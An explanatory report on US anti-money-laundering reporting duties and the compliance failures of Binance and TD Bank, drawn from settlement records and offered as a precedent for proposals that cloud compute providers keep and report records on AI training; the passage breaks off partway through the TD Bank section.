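# TD Bank, Binance and Danske Bank: how reliably firms keep and report records for the state, and what follows for cloud providers

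## The duties that make a private firm a deputy of the state

Banks and many other financial firms must identify their customers, keep records about them, monitor their transactions and report suspicious activity to the government. In the United States, these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) and its regulations. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers them. The duties are mainly meant to combat money laundering, which is disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income.

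Three large firms have admitted to serious failures related to such duties: the Danish lender Danske Bank in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2023, and TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, in 2024. Binance filed no reports of suspicious activity, TD Bank's monitoring software missed most of the bank's transactions, and Danske Bank's Estonian business gave false answers to other banks that relied on it. These cases are now relevant to cloud computing too, because some researchers want cloud companies to keep and report comparable records about the use of computing power.

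### Why the state enlists firms

A deputy is a private firm that the law requires to watch its customers and inform the state about them. Policy scholars call such a firm a regulatory intermediary. The law gives banks this duty because they already meet the customers, hold the account histories and see payments as they happen, while the government knows none of this unless someone passes it on.

Finance is only one example. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point to airlines, which must keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and to telephone and internet companies, which in some countries must retain data on their customers' activity for a fixed time. The state wants banks to supply leads and evidence. Alongside *Filing of reports* (2011), the Code of Federal Regulations contains a formal finding by the Treasury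 Secretary that the reports have "a high degree of usefulness" in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations.

The arrangement costs the state little, but it makes the state depend on firms that earn their revenue from the customers they monitor. When a firm fails to report something, the authorities usually have no records of their own that would reveal the omission.

### One deposit, five duties

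Suppose a woman who runs a café opens an account at an American bank and, some months later, hands a teller $12,000 in cash. Even if none of this is criminal, the bank has five duties, and it can perform some while failing at others.

The bank began collecting customer information before the cash arrived. The customer identification rule in *Subpart B—Programs*, published in the eCFR (the federal government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), normally requires a bank to obtain a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number before it opens an account. The bank must then verify the person's identity within a reasonable time, for instance from a driver's licence or by checking a credit agency's data. If the café is a company, the bank must also identify each person who owns 25 percent or more of it and one person who controls it, as the law firm Holland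 & Knight explains in *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). The bank must also understand what the account is for, so that it can tell whether $12,000 is a normal week's takings.

Bankers use "know your customer", or KYC, as a loose term for all of this. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) separates verifying identity, identifying owners and continuing to study the customer's behaviour, because each provides different information. For example, a valid passport does not show why an account exists.

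The bank must collect more information when it accepts the cash. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use, the bank must verify and record the name and address of whoever presents the money, and must record the identity, account number and taxpayer number of anyone that person acts for. It must also record the number of the document it checked. A teller may not simply enter "known customer", even after serving the café owner every week for years.

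The bank must then keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must keep its notes on how it verified those details for five years after making them.

Monitoring means comparing transactions with each other and with what the bank knows. Large banks do much of this with software that uses rules, called scenarios, to raise alerts for staff to investigate. If the café owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon, a bank that knows both deposits are hers must treat them as one deposit of $12,000. If she deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday, neither day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank doesn't have to file an automatic report. But she may have split the money to avoid that report, which is illegal and is called structuring. A bank that suspects structuring must report the suspicion, but it will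 only suspect it if it compares deposits across days.

The simplest reporting duty is the currency transaction report (CTR), which a bank must file for every cash transaction of more than $10,000. eCFR's *Filing of reports* requires the bank to file within 15 days and keep a copy for five years. Certain commercial customers can qualify for an exemption. Otherwise the duty depends only on the amount, so the bank must report the $12,000 deposit even if the teller and the branch manager see nothing suspicious and the software doesn't flag it.

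Some months later an examiner asks how the bank handles deposits of this kind, and the bank's duty to answer truthfully begins. Examiners may read the bank's correspondence with FinCEN's filing system, its internal audits and its records of staff who overrode the software that adds up cash. The bank itself produces much of this material, so it can fail in this duty whatever it did earlier. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that Swedbank agreed in July 2026 to pay $50 million to New York's financial regulator, which had accused it of withholding critical information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. The penalty was for the bank's lack of candour and did not address the underlying conduct.

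Other firms also ask questions. The customer identification rule lets a bank rely on another regulated institution's identity checks if that institution certifies every year that it has its own programme in place. A correspondent bank, which processes payments in its own currency for a foreign bank, also depends on what the foreign bank tells it about customers it has never met.

### Suspicion, and the machinery behind it

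The suspicious activity report (SAR) differs from the CTR in that it requires judgement. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file one when a transaction, or several taken together, involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise such money.
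- Someone has designed the transaction to evade the BSA's own requirements, as in structuring.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank, having examined the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation.

The words "has reason to suspect" matter because they extend the duty to report to a bank that had the warning signs in its files but drew no conclusion from them. Federal bank regulators also set some further triggers for reporting. The FFIEC manual's section on suspicious activity lists crimes by insiders in any amount, and crimes of $25,000 or more even when the bank cannot identify a suspect.

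A bank normally has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect, it may take up to 60 days. If the scheme is still in progress, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Because the period begins only on detection, a bank that detects nothing never faces a deadline, so the law also needs to require firms to look for suspicious activity.

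The regulations require a bank to maintain an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme with at least five parts, often called the five pillars: internal controls, independent testing of those controls, one or more named people responsible for day-to-day compliance, training for the relevant staff, and procedures for understanding customers and monitoring them continuously. FinCEN can penalise a bank for an inadequate programme as well as for individual reports that it missed. Having each pillar on paper is not enough. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), its settlement with TD Bank, states that appointing a compliance officer does not satisfy the rule unless the board also gives that officer authority, independence and resources.

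The bank may not tell the café owner that it has filed a SAR. It must refuse to hand over the report, even under subpoena, and must tell FinCEN about the request. In return, the law protects it from liability to the people it reports. According to Morrison Foerster, US regulators reminded banks in September 2026 that they may still discuss the underlying facts with a customer and ask where the money came from. The secrecy is justified, mainly because a launderer who is warned will move the money. But it also prevents customers, journalists and academics from checking whether a particular bank reports what it should.

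These figures apply to banks, and BSA duties vary by type of financial business. The rules may also change. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed focusing supervision and enforcement on "significant or systematic failures" rather than technical lapses, and the advisory firm BDO (2026) still listed the change as a proposal in August. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that his department was working on higher SAR and CTR thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. None of this alters the standard for the three cases, which concern earlier conduct.

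### What reaches the state and what stays with the firm

The American system mixes two designs. CTRs and SARs go to FinCEN, which holds them centrally. The material behind a SAR, such as account statements or the investigator's notes, stays with the bank for five years from the filing, and the bank must hand it over when FinCEN, a law enforcement agency or a supervising regulator asks. The regulation treats these papers as part of the filing although they never leave the building. (Whether the state should hold more of the records itself is a separate argument, about which checks work.)

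The Treasury therefore learns of the café owner's $12,000 within about two weeks. It does not learn of the $300 she deposits on an ordinary Thursday, or of any pattern in those deposits, unless the bank finds the pattern suspicious and reports it.

A missing CTR is fairly easy to prove later, because anyone with the bank's cash records can reapply the $10,000 test. Proving that a SAR is missing requires an argument about what the bank had reason to suspect at the time. In both cases, the evidence is held by the firm that failed to report. If it kept good records, investigators can order a lookback, a review of old transactions to find and file the reports it should have made, but the review can recover little if the firm never collected the information.

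### How to read a settlement

Most of what outsiders know about failures of this kind comes from settlement papers, which mix facts the firm has admitted with findings it has not. A company that pleads guilty admits facts to a criminal court. Under a consent order, a regulator sets out its findings and the firm accepts a penalty and conditions, sometimes without conceding every finding. TD Bank did both, and in its settlement with FinCEN it admits only the facts in its plea agreements of October 10, 2024, and "neither admits nor denies" the rest.

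Binance did the same a year earlier. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), Binance admits only what it had admitted in its plea agreement of November 21, 2023. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the order is 92 pages long, with about fifty pages of factual allegations, and Binance neither admits nor denies anything outside the plea.

The admitted facts are the most reliable. A company has reason to concede as little as it can, so the full misconduct was probably at least as serious as what it admitted, though prosecutors and defendants bargain over the wording. The other findings come from an agency that investigated the firm. They deserve serious weight, but no court has tested them, and a firm that has settled has little reason to dispute them in public. It seems sensible to trust quoted internal documents and transaction counts more than the agency's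 adjectives. "TD Bank admitted" is accurate for the first group of facts, and "FinCEN found" for the second.

Binance also settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets. In the order that CFTC (2023) obtained, the company again admits the facts in its plea, but because this repeats the same admission, it adds less evidence than it appears to. A settlement also cannot show how often firms across the industry fail, or even give a fair picture of everything the firm did, because it is written to justify a penalty.

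FinCEN describes TD Bank's failures as "willful", a term that in civil enforcement of the BSA covers more than deliberate failures. The government need only show reckless disregard, meaning roughly that the firm ignored a serious and obvious risk, or willful blindness, meaning that it avoided confirming what it suspected. It need not show that the firm knew it was breaking the law or had a bad motive. TD Bank's settlement with FinCEN states that the bank admits willfulness only in this civil sense. A bank that leaves a known gap in its monitoring because repairs cost money could meet that test without intending to help launderers.

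### The same role for computing power

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers, the firms that rent out or run large amounts of computing power, should become similar deputies for artificial intelligence. Training and running the most advanced AI systems takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the provider already knows whom it bills and roughly how its hardware is being used. It could keep records of that use, verify who its large customers are and, where the law required it, report to the authorities. They make the proposal because AI companies' reports on themselves may not be reliable, and they cite anti-money-laundering rules as a precedent. Danske Bank, Binance and TD Bank failed at duties under such rules, so it matters which duties they failed at and why. The same problem with self-reporting can arise with compute providers, because some AI developers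 run their own data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. A provider in that position would be informing the state about itself or a business partner.

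## Binance: an exchange that filed no suspicious activity reports

Binance opened its cryptocurrency exchange on July 14, 2017, and by 2021 it handled roughly half of all spot trading (buying and selling for immediate delivery) on centralised exchanges. In its first six years it filed no suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the US Treasury, and for four of those years it let people open accounts without giving their names.

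American law covered Binance because of its American customers. A foreign company counts as a US "money services business" if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States, and FinCEN found that Binance had more than a million American users. Such a business must register with FinCEN within 180 days of opening, but Binance never registered. It must also have an AML programme within 90 days of opening and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, compared with $5,000 or more for banks.

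FinCEN's findings cover the period from the exchange's opening to July 30, 2023, while the admissions in Binance's plea agreement cover August 2017 to October 2022. Most of the detail therefore comes from FinCEN's findings rather than Binance's admissions, but much of it comes from the company's own messages and internal reports.

The controls that Binance should have had within three months arrived over almost five years:

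| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Binance opens with no AML controls |
| April 2018 | It hires its first chief compliance officer |
| July 2018 | It writes its first AML programme, nine months late |
| June 2019 | It begins AML training, for selected staff |
| Summer 2019 | It starts to identify American users by their internet addresses |
| March 2020 | It arranges the first audit of its AML programme |
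| August 2021 | It stops opening accounts for people who give only an email address |
| May 2022 | It deals with the older email-only accounts |
| July 2023 | FinCEN's period ends, still without a SAR |

Some of these steps achieved very little. The 2020 audit examined 31 accounts on an exchange with millions of trades, and all 31 belonged to customers who had identified themselves. The auditors tested no transactions, so they could not have noticed that reports were missing. FinCEN also judged that the first chief compliance officer, who stayed until early 2022, knew too little about compliance for the job.

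### An account for an email address

Until August 2021, anyone could open a "Tier One" account at Binance with only an email address. The holder could swap one cryptocurrency for another and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, which was at times worth more than $130,000. Binance described this as a risk-based approach, meaning that it checked small customers less than large ones.

That argument is reasonable in general, but Binance applied the limit to each account, and its staff had neither the training nor the tools to notice when one person opened several. Someone with fifty email addresses could therefore withdraw almost a hundred bitcoin a day without giving a name.

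Criminals worked this out quickly. BestMixer, a service that mixed its customers' bitcoin to hide its origin, moved more than $40 million through several Binance accounts in thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin. Hackers robbed another exchange, Zaif, in September 2018, and 1,451.7 of the stolen bitcoin then passed through Binance in amounts of 1.99 to 2. A senior manager advised against spending more effort on the accounts involved. "It's a type of standard money laundering," he wrote, though he offered to give the police documents if they asked.

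In August 2018 a contractor warned Binance's chief compliance officer that a hacking group with more than $130 million in stolen funds seemed to be cashing out just below the two-bitcoin limit. In March 2019 a contractor told the company that screening customers properly required at least a first and last name. Sanctions lists consist largely of names, so a firm that holds only a customer's email address cannot check that customer against them.

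Binance also allowed certain brokers to open an unlimited number of subaccounts for their own clients, who could trade on the exchange without registering or giving Binance even an email address. Until the end of 2021, Binance did not require these brokers to confirm that they checked their clients' identities. Some of the brokers were in effect exchanges inside Binance. One was Garantex, which the US later sanctioned. FinCEN cites close to 100,000 transfers between Binance and Garantex from March 2019 to 2022. Binance itself warned readers on its educational website that nested exchanges of this kind often have weak identity checks and support money laundering.

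Binance still had about 100 such brokers in November 2022, after it had tightened its rules. FinCEN reviewed roughly half of them and found 22 that appeared to place no restrictions on American users. FinCEN also traced one American trading firm that had changed its registration with Binance three times to avoid the rules. When Binance's identity checks improved, the firm kept trading by becoming a broker's client.

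### How Binance kept its American customers

In June 2019 Binance announced that it would stop serving American traders on its main exchange. A separate company, Binance.us, opened for them in September and registered with FinCEN. On the main exchange, Binance began checking each user's IP address, which roughly shows where the user is connecting from. But a user with an American address only had to declare that he was not American. Binance accepted these declarations until January 2021, even when its own files contradicted them.

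Binance described the system differently to officials. In August 2019, a state regulator that supervised one of Binance's partners asked how the exchange kept Americans out. Binance replied that it blocked users it determined were in the United States, and that staff also checked by hand for Americans who disguised their location. According to FinCEN, it did neither. Most users at that time had not gone through any identity check in which staff could have spotted them. Binance therefore also failed to answer truthfully, although its failures to collect and report were larger.

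The customers it most wanted to keep were the large trading firms in its VIP programme. VIP users produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of trading volume in 2019, and in October 2020 a single American one accounted for 12 percent of everything traded on the exchange. Senior managers held meetings about how to get these firms around Binance's own restrictions. The method depended on what Binance already knew:

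- If a firm had supplied documents showing that it was American, staff contacted it privately and asked for new documents in the name of an offshore entity.
- If a firm had supplied no documents, the IP address was the only evidence against it. Staff encouraged it to use a virtual private network (VPN), a service that replaces the user's IP address with one from somewhere else.

Binance began with the 22 most active American VIPs. When the chief executive asked how the change of documents would work, a senior manager answered that staff would handle it case by case and offline, and that "there is no work order record". Explaining the policy to a colleague in February 2020, the chief compliance officer wrote that "on the surface we cannot be seen to have US users", but that Binance should get them through "other creative means". In October that year the chief executive wrote "Don't leave anything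 in writing" at the end of a message saying he wanted someone to warn a trading firm against connecting from an American address.

Binance knew that one customer, a firm FinCEN calls Customer A, had American links. The firm's file had listed its country as the USA since January 2018 and contained an employee's American passport and a chart naming the American who owned most of the firm. In October 2020 an employee asked Binance's chief compliance officer to exempt the firm from the rule on American links. The officer said that management had grown more cautious because US authorities had just charged BitMEX, a rival exchange, but that he would approve the exemption if the business team still wanted the customer. He approved it the same day.

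Managers also altered internal statistics. Finance reports had shown since January 2020 that a substantial share of users were American. Late that year, a senior manager told the employee in charge of the database to change the country code from "U.S." to "UNKWN" and to restrict who could see the data. The next month's report no longer listed the United States, and it listed roughly the same share of users as having no known country.

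FinCEN regards Binance.us as part of the concealment. In 2018 senior managers received two presentations proposing an American company that would draw regulators' attention and "insulate Binance". They rejected the idea in a message to the person who had proposed it. But after the launch, the chief compliance officer wrote that regulators could now reach Binance's past conduct through the American company, and the chief financial officer replied that this had been one of the company's purposes. The rejection counts in Binance's favour, but the officers' later messages give reason to doubt that it was sincere.

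### Why there were no reports

FinCEN identified "well over a hundred thousand" suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported, and Binance reported none of them. The same order also mentions "hundreds of thousands", so the lower figure is safer to use. The chief compliance officer told colleagues that senior management's policy was never to report suspicious transactions, so the failure can't be explained by an overworked young company missing deadlines.

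In many cases staff had the evidence. Contractors linked deposit addresses at Binance to millions of dollars from Nozelesn, a type of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays). Once, in 2019, the chief compliance officer told his team to do nothing because the addresses belonged to a high-value client. In July 2020 a contractor flagged accounts associated with ISIS and Hamas. The chief compliance officer called this "[e]xtremely dangerous for our company" and told staff to check whether the customer was a VIP. If so, they were to close the account but let the customer take his money.

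Hydra, a Russian site that sold drugs and stolen data, accounted for the largest sums that FinCEN ties to one criminal market. Binance's users completed more than 15,000 direct transactions with it, each above $2,000 and together worth more than $250 million. At least 25 customers each received over $1 million from Hydra. In July 2020 Binance staff discussed a valuable client whose account had become "tainted" by such money. They suggested telling him to be more careful and to come back with a new account.

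Binance also had a procedure for warning VIPs about investigations. Staff were to contact a VIP whose account had been frozen or unfrozen. They could not tell the customer to run, because Binance might then face a lawsuit, but mentioning that an agency had investigated the account was "usually a good enough hint".

Binance helped the police in many individual cases. FinCEN acknowledges this repeatedly, and mentions that Israeli authorities seized Hamas-linked funds several times with Binance's cooperation. But until at least August 2021, Binance tried to make American agents sign a promise to cover its legal costs before it would answer their requests. Answering requests also cannot replace filing SARs, because an agent who sends a subpoena already knows which account to ask about, while a SAR is mainly useful for accounts that no investigator has heard of.

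FinCEN could count the missing reports because Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, the blockchain, which has no public equivalent in banking. The ledger shows wallet addresses instead of names, but analysts have worked out which addresses belong to Hydra, to particular ransomware gangs and to large exchanges. FinCEN could therefore see money moving from a known criminal wallet to Binance without relying on Binance's records.

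The count probably still understates the problem. This kind of analysis does not work on Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide senders and amounts, and Binance handled almost twice as much Monero as the next exchange. It is also impossible to judge whether a transaction is out of character for a customer known only by an email address.

### What a lookback can recover

The settlement requires a lookback by an outside consultant, who can only work with what exists:

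| Information | What happened to it | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts, dates and wallet addresses | Binance's systems and the public ledgers hold them | Good |
| IP addresses | Binance kept enough to estimate trades with Iran back to 2017, but VPNs disguised some locations | Partial |
| Names of email-only customers | Binance did not ask for them | Poor, unless the customer stayed and later gave a name |
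| Names of brokers' clients | Binance left identification to the brokers | Dependent on what each broker kept |
| True locations of American VIPs | Staff helped some of them replace accurate documents | Fair where older documents survive |

Suppose a customer received twenty payments from Hydra in 2019 and withdrew the money in amounts just below the two-bitcoin limit. Years later, a consultant can find those transactions and describe the pattern in a SAR, which may help investigators connect wallets. But if the customer gave only an email address and closed the account before May 2022, the SAR won't include a name. The police might still identify him through the email provider or an IP address, although a careful criminal would have disguised both.

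Customers with something to hide had the most reason to leave when Binance began asking for documents. The missing names therefore probably belong disproportionately to the people investigators would most like to find. This is an inference from customers' incentives, and no source measures it.

The delay also makes the recovered reports less useful. FinCEN gave the consultant until May 2025 to finish and Binance another 90 days to file, with a right to one 60-day extension. Some reports would therefore arrive seven years after the transaction, far too late for anyone to freeze the money. The review covers January 1, 2018 to December 31, 2022, which leaves out Binance's first five months and the last seven months of the period in which FinCEN found violations.

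### The settlement

Binance settled with four authorities on November 21, 2023. In the criminal case, the company admitted to anti-money-laundering failures, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. FinCEN imposed a separate civil penalty.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, settled with Binance over 1,667,153 apparent violations. Binance had matched American users with users in sanctioned countries (OFAC, 2023). An exchange pairs buyers and sellers automatically, so an American could trade with someone in Iran without either knowing. *Binance and Its CEO, Changpeng Zhao, Agree to Pay $2.85 Billion* (CFTC, 2023) announced the fourth settlement, which concerned derivatives trading and included a payment by Zhao, the founder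 and chief executive.

| Authority | Announced amount |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | over $4 billion |
| FinCEN | $3.4 billion |
| OFAC | $968.6 million |
| CFTC | $2.85 billion, including Zhao's share |
| What Binance agreed to pay altogether | about $4.316 billion |

The announced amounts add up to more than $11 billion, but the authorities counted many of the same dollars more than once. FinCEN, for example, imposed a $3.4 billion penalty but credited $2.47 billion that Binance was already paying to the Justice Department and the CFTC, and suspended another $150 million. That left $780 million for Binance to pay to the Treasury.

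The $2.47 billion, the $780 million and OFAC's $968.6 million add up to about $4.22 billion, roughly $100 million less than the total FinCEN gives. FinCEN's order does not itemise the difference. The $4.3 billion figure is the right one for the cost of the settlement, because quoting the individual penalties side by side makes it look more than twice as large.

The law would have allowed FinCEN to seek a larger penalty. The maximum for each wilful failure to file a SAR was at least $67,544. If each of 100,000 suspicious transactions counted as a separate violation, the maximum for those alone would have been about $6.75 billion.

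Binance also agreed to leave the United States completely and to review its 35 most lucrative users every year to confirm that no Americans remained. It had to pay for an independent monitor for five years. FinCEN chooses the monitor from candidates that Binance proposes, and may end the term early or extend it by up to a year. The same monitor reviews the company's sanctions compliance, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2023).

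A separate consultant would examine the AML programme, including whether the chief executive's office or the VIP team could still overrule compliance staff. If FinCEN decides that Binance has broken any of these undertakings, the company must pay the suspended $150 million within ten days.

### Zhao's sentence and pardon

Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective AML programme. He resigned and agreed to pay a $50 million fine, American Banker reported in *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines*. The plea also barred him from running Binance for three years, starting when a monitor was appointed, according to Blockworks' *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao's plea deal*. Binance's former chief compliance officer agreed to pay the CFTC $1.5 million, according to *Binance Settles Multiple Enforcement Actions*.

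Zhao served four months in prison in 2024, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon did not cancel the company's settlement, and federal officials have continued to investigate activity on the exchange.

### The Iranian transfers

The most serious allegations since the plea concern Iran. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal described an internal investigation at Binance (carried by Hindustan Times as *Justice department probes Iran's use of Binance to evade sanctions*). Employees had flagged $1.7 billion moving from Chinese clients into wallets that Iran used to finance armed groups such as Yemen's Houthis. More than $1 billion of it came from Blessed Trust, a Hong Kong payments company that was Binance's business partner. Binance suspended the employees in November 2025, soon after they raised the matter. The Journal relied on internal reports and unnamed sources,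 so its account is weaker evidence than the 2023 admissions, but much stronger than rumour.

Binance rejects most of this. It told the Journal that it did not terminate any investigator for raising concerns, and that those who left did so for individual reasons. This does not fully address the reported suspensions. Binance also said that the investigation continued and led it to close Blessed Trust's account early in 2026, and that no user dealt directly with a sanctioned entity. By its count, only $24 million reached wallets associated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

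The $1.7 billion and $24 million figures measure different things. The employees counted money flowing to a network of wallets that they linked to Iran's financing of its allies. Binance counted money that reached wallets tied to one organisation after passing through several other wallets. Both figures could be accurate. Which is more relevant depends on how many steps a firm should follow money after it leaves the platform, and how confidently anyone can identify the owners of the wallets along the way. Binance's figure cannot show that the remaining transfers were innocent, because a firm must report a suspicion well before it can prove where the money went.

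In September 2026 the Justice Department took up the same transfers, asking a court to confiscate about $61 million in cryptocurrency that it described as proceeds of Iranian black-market oil. According to CoinGape's *Binance Executive Moved Money Tied to Drug Traffickers, New York Times*, the complaint names Blessed Trust and a second Hong Kong company, Hexa Whale, and describes flows of more than $1.5 billion through Binance accounts. That is much closer to the employees' figure than to Binance's, although prosecutors may have counted a different set of transfers from either. The complaint does not accuse Binance of a crime, and Binance says it worked with law enforcement to shut the network down.

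Binance knew who Blessed Trust was, and its own staff found the pattern, which suggests that its collection and monitoring were better than before 2021. The dispute is about what happened after staff found the pattern. Binance says it meets all its reporting obligations, but outsiders cannot verify this because SARs are secret.

### Two monitors, one of them hard to trace

The Treasury's monitor is due to serve until 2029. According to Hindustan Times, Binance asked Treasury officials in 2025 to remove the monitor and has blocked many of the monitor's requests for information. The monitor has since asked about the Iranian transactions and Blessed Trust.

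On April 19, 2026, the Treasury wrote to Binance, asking for records and employee interviews about possible sanctions violations. Binance replied on April 28 and promised full cooperation, a person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg, whose report Mint published as *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). The company said publicly that it was giving the monitor "full cooperation and transparency". That statement contradicts the reports of blocked requests, unless Binance changed its behavior in the spring. The monitor's view is not public.

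In the same month, PYMNTS's *Binance Sees Wave of Senior Compliance Staff Departures* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the chief compliance officer hired after the settlement hoped to leave, and that senior staff in sanctions and investigations had already left. Binance attributed the departures to natural turnover and performance management, and said the chief compliance officer had no exit date. A federal judge that April dismissed a lawsuit accusing Binance and Zhao of helping to move funds to terrorist groups, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown an association between Binance and terrorist activity.

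The plea agreement provided for a second monitor, answerable to the Justice Department. *Binance Pleads Guilty and Pays $4.3B Fine* (2023), a law firm's note, gives the term as three years. If this monitor started at about the same time as the Treasury's, the term would run into 2027. It is unclear whether the second monitor is still at work or the department has ended the arrangement. The 2026 reports of friction with a monitor concern the Treasury's, and the Justice Department's recent public remarks about Binance do not settle the question.

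### The review of the settlement

In an October 2026 interview, Tysen Duva, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, disclosed that officials were reviewing whether Binance had complied with the 2023 settlement (The Straits Times, *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal*). He did not say that Binance had broken the agreement, and he praised it and other companies for helping against online fraud. The settlement requires Binance to tell the government about any evidence of money laundering or sanctions violations at the company. If it has not done so, prosecutors could revive the original charges and seek billions of dollars more.

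Binance replied that it was continually improving its controls and was committed to cooperating with law enforcement. It had said in February that more than 1,500 people, about a quarter of its workforce, worked on compliance. This is a real change for a company that opened without a compliance officer, but the number of compliance staff does not show whether managers act on what those staff find.

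A case reported on December 1 concerns a senior Binance executive in Latin America who had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users who had dealings with drug traffickers. International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Binance had known of his part in some suspicious transactions for more than a year and had even named him to US authorities in answer to subpoenas. Binance restricted his account only in June 2026, when an internal investigator began to look into the matter.

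An auditor then told executives that the man was central to the Latin American business and might need three months to hand over his work. Binance dismissed him on August 19 and sent its findings to the Justice Department. CoinGape reported that Binance's chief legal officer conceded the dismissal had taken too long. None of this establishes that Binance knowingly helped traffickers. World Journal's *紐時：幣安觸犯反洗錢法3年後 仍為販毒集團、伊朗軍方提供便利*, a Chinese-language account of the same investigation, reports that federal prosecutors in Manhattan have been asking former employees how the exchange detects suspicious transactions.

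## TD Bank: a monitoring system that missed most transactions

TD Bank had most of what Binance lacked. It knew its customers' names, employed a compliance officer with relevant credentials, ran monitoring software and filed thousands of reports with FinCEN. It also kept ledgers that recorded the payments. But from January 2018 to April 2024, its software examined only about 8 percent of the bank's transactions, and the bank had no other effective way to check the rest.

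TD Bank is the American arm of Toronto-Dominion Bank, the second-largest bank in Canada. It has more than 10 million customers and over 1,100 branches, mostly along the East Coast. The bank and its American holding company pleaded guilty to federal charges on October 10, 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), sets out the case. Then-Attorney General Merrick Garland said in remarks published by the Department that the bank had admitted central facts in its plea agreement and statement of facts. FinCEN's order covers a longer period, from 2012 to May 2024, and adds many figures and internal messages beyond those admissions.

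FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already penalised TD Bank in September 2013. They imposed a combined $37.5 million penalty because the bank had failed to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in a Ponzi scheme on time. In that case the software raised numerous alerts, but poorly trained staff did not act on them. The OCC also found that TD Bank needed procedures for adding new monitoring scenarios as risks changed. The bank did not have a full framework for this until September 2021.

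### A budget that was not supposed to grow

TD expected every department to keep its costs level from year to year, which managers called the "flat cost paradigm". This included the anti-money-laundering (AML) department, even though it had more to monitor as the bank added customers and products. TD spent less on American AML work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while the American bank's profits rose by about 26 percent.

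The global head of AML, who worked for the Canadian parent, knew that this was a problem. In a 2019 email to the executive responsible for his budget, he referred to the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget then stayed roughly the same. Both he and the officer in charge of American compliance listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments, so the people best placed to ask for more money had a personal reason not to. FinCEN found that TD Bank knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers", but it does not publish the figures behind this comparison.

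The shortage first showed in the backlogs. In 2018 TD Bank had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for an investigator and roughly 3,000 overdue investigations and subpoena responses. When a senior executive questioned in 2019 whether the programme had enough resources, the global head responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank cleared this backlog in 2020 with more permanent staff, overtime and contractors, whose work some employees described as shoddy. During the backlogs it filed more than 6,000 SARs late, covering over $500 million of suspicious activity.

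Clearing the alerts created another backlog because investigators found more customers whose accounts they wanted to close, and until about the summer of 2019 only one employee reviewed the requests to close retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021 the bank took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding that the customer was too risky. Those customers made another $5.16 billion in transactions during the delays. One was a brokerage firm based in Ecuador that had conducted over $200 million in suspicious foreign transactions. Investigators asked in October 2018 to close its accounts, and the bank closed them in July 2019.

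TD Bank also had software that was supposed to give each customer a risk score. In September 2019, AML staff told a committee of senior executives that 1.6 million customers had never received one. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against a special effort to deal with these customers, partly because it would compete with other projects. Instead, its members discussed how staff should "align" on what they told regulators about risk scores.

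### Scenarios left almost unchanged for eight years

TD Bank installed its monitoring software in 2008 with the vendor's standard scenarios and did not consider whether they suited its products. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank added no new scenarios from at least 2014 to late 2022 and made no substantive changes to the existing ones. It removed at least nine. FinCEN mentions a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts conflict about the start of this period unless the bank added them all in 2013, but they agree about the years that followed.

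The explanation is partly technical. In late 2016 the bank began to upgrade the software and stopped changing scenarios during the upgrade. It expected to finish in October 2017 but took until December 2019. By then it was considering replacing the system, so it stopped making changes again. It began phasing in the replacement in August 2024. Pausing for a few months during an upgrade is reasonable, but TD Bank's two pauses ran almost back to back for most of a decade.

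Cost was also a factor. At a budget meeting in August 2019, executives postponed a project to develop American scenarios because it meant "new data and a lot of work effort". The bank never completed it.

Some of the resulting gaps were basic:

- No scenario compared a customer's behaviour with that customer's own past, which is a standard way to notice that something has changed.
- A Fortune 500 company and a one-person business had the same dollar thresholds.
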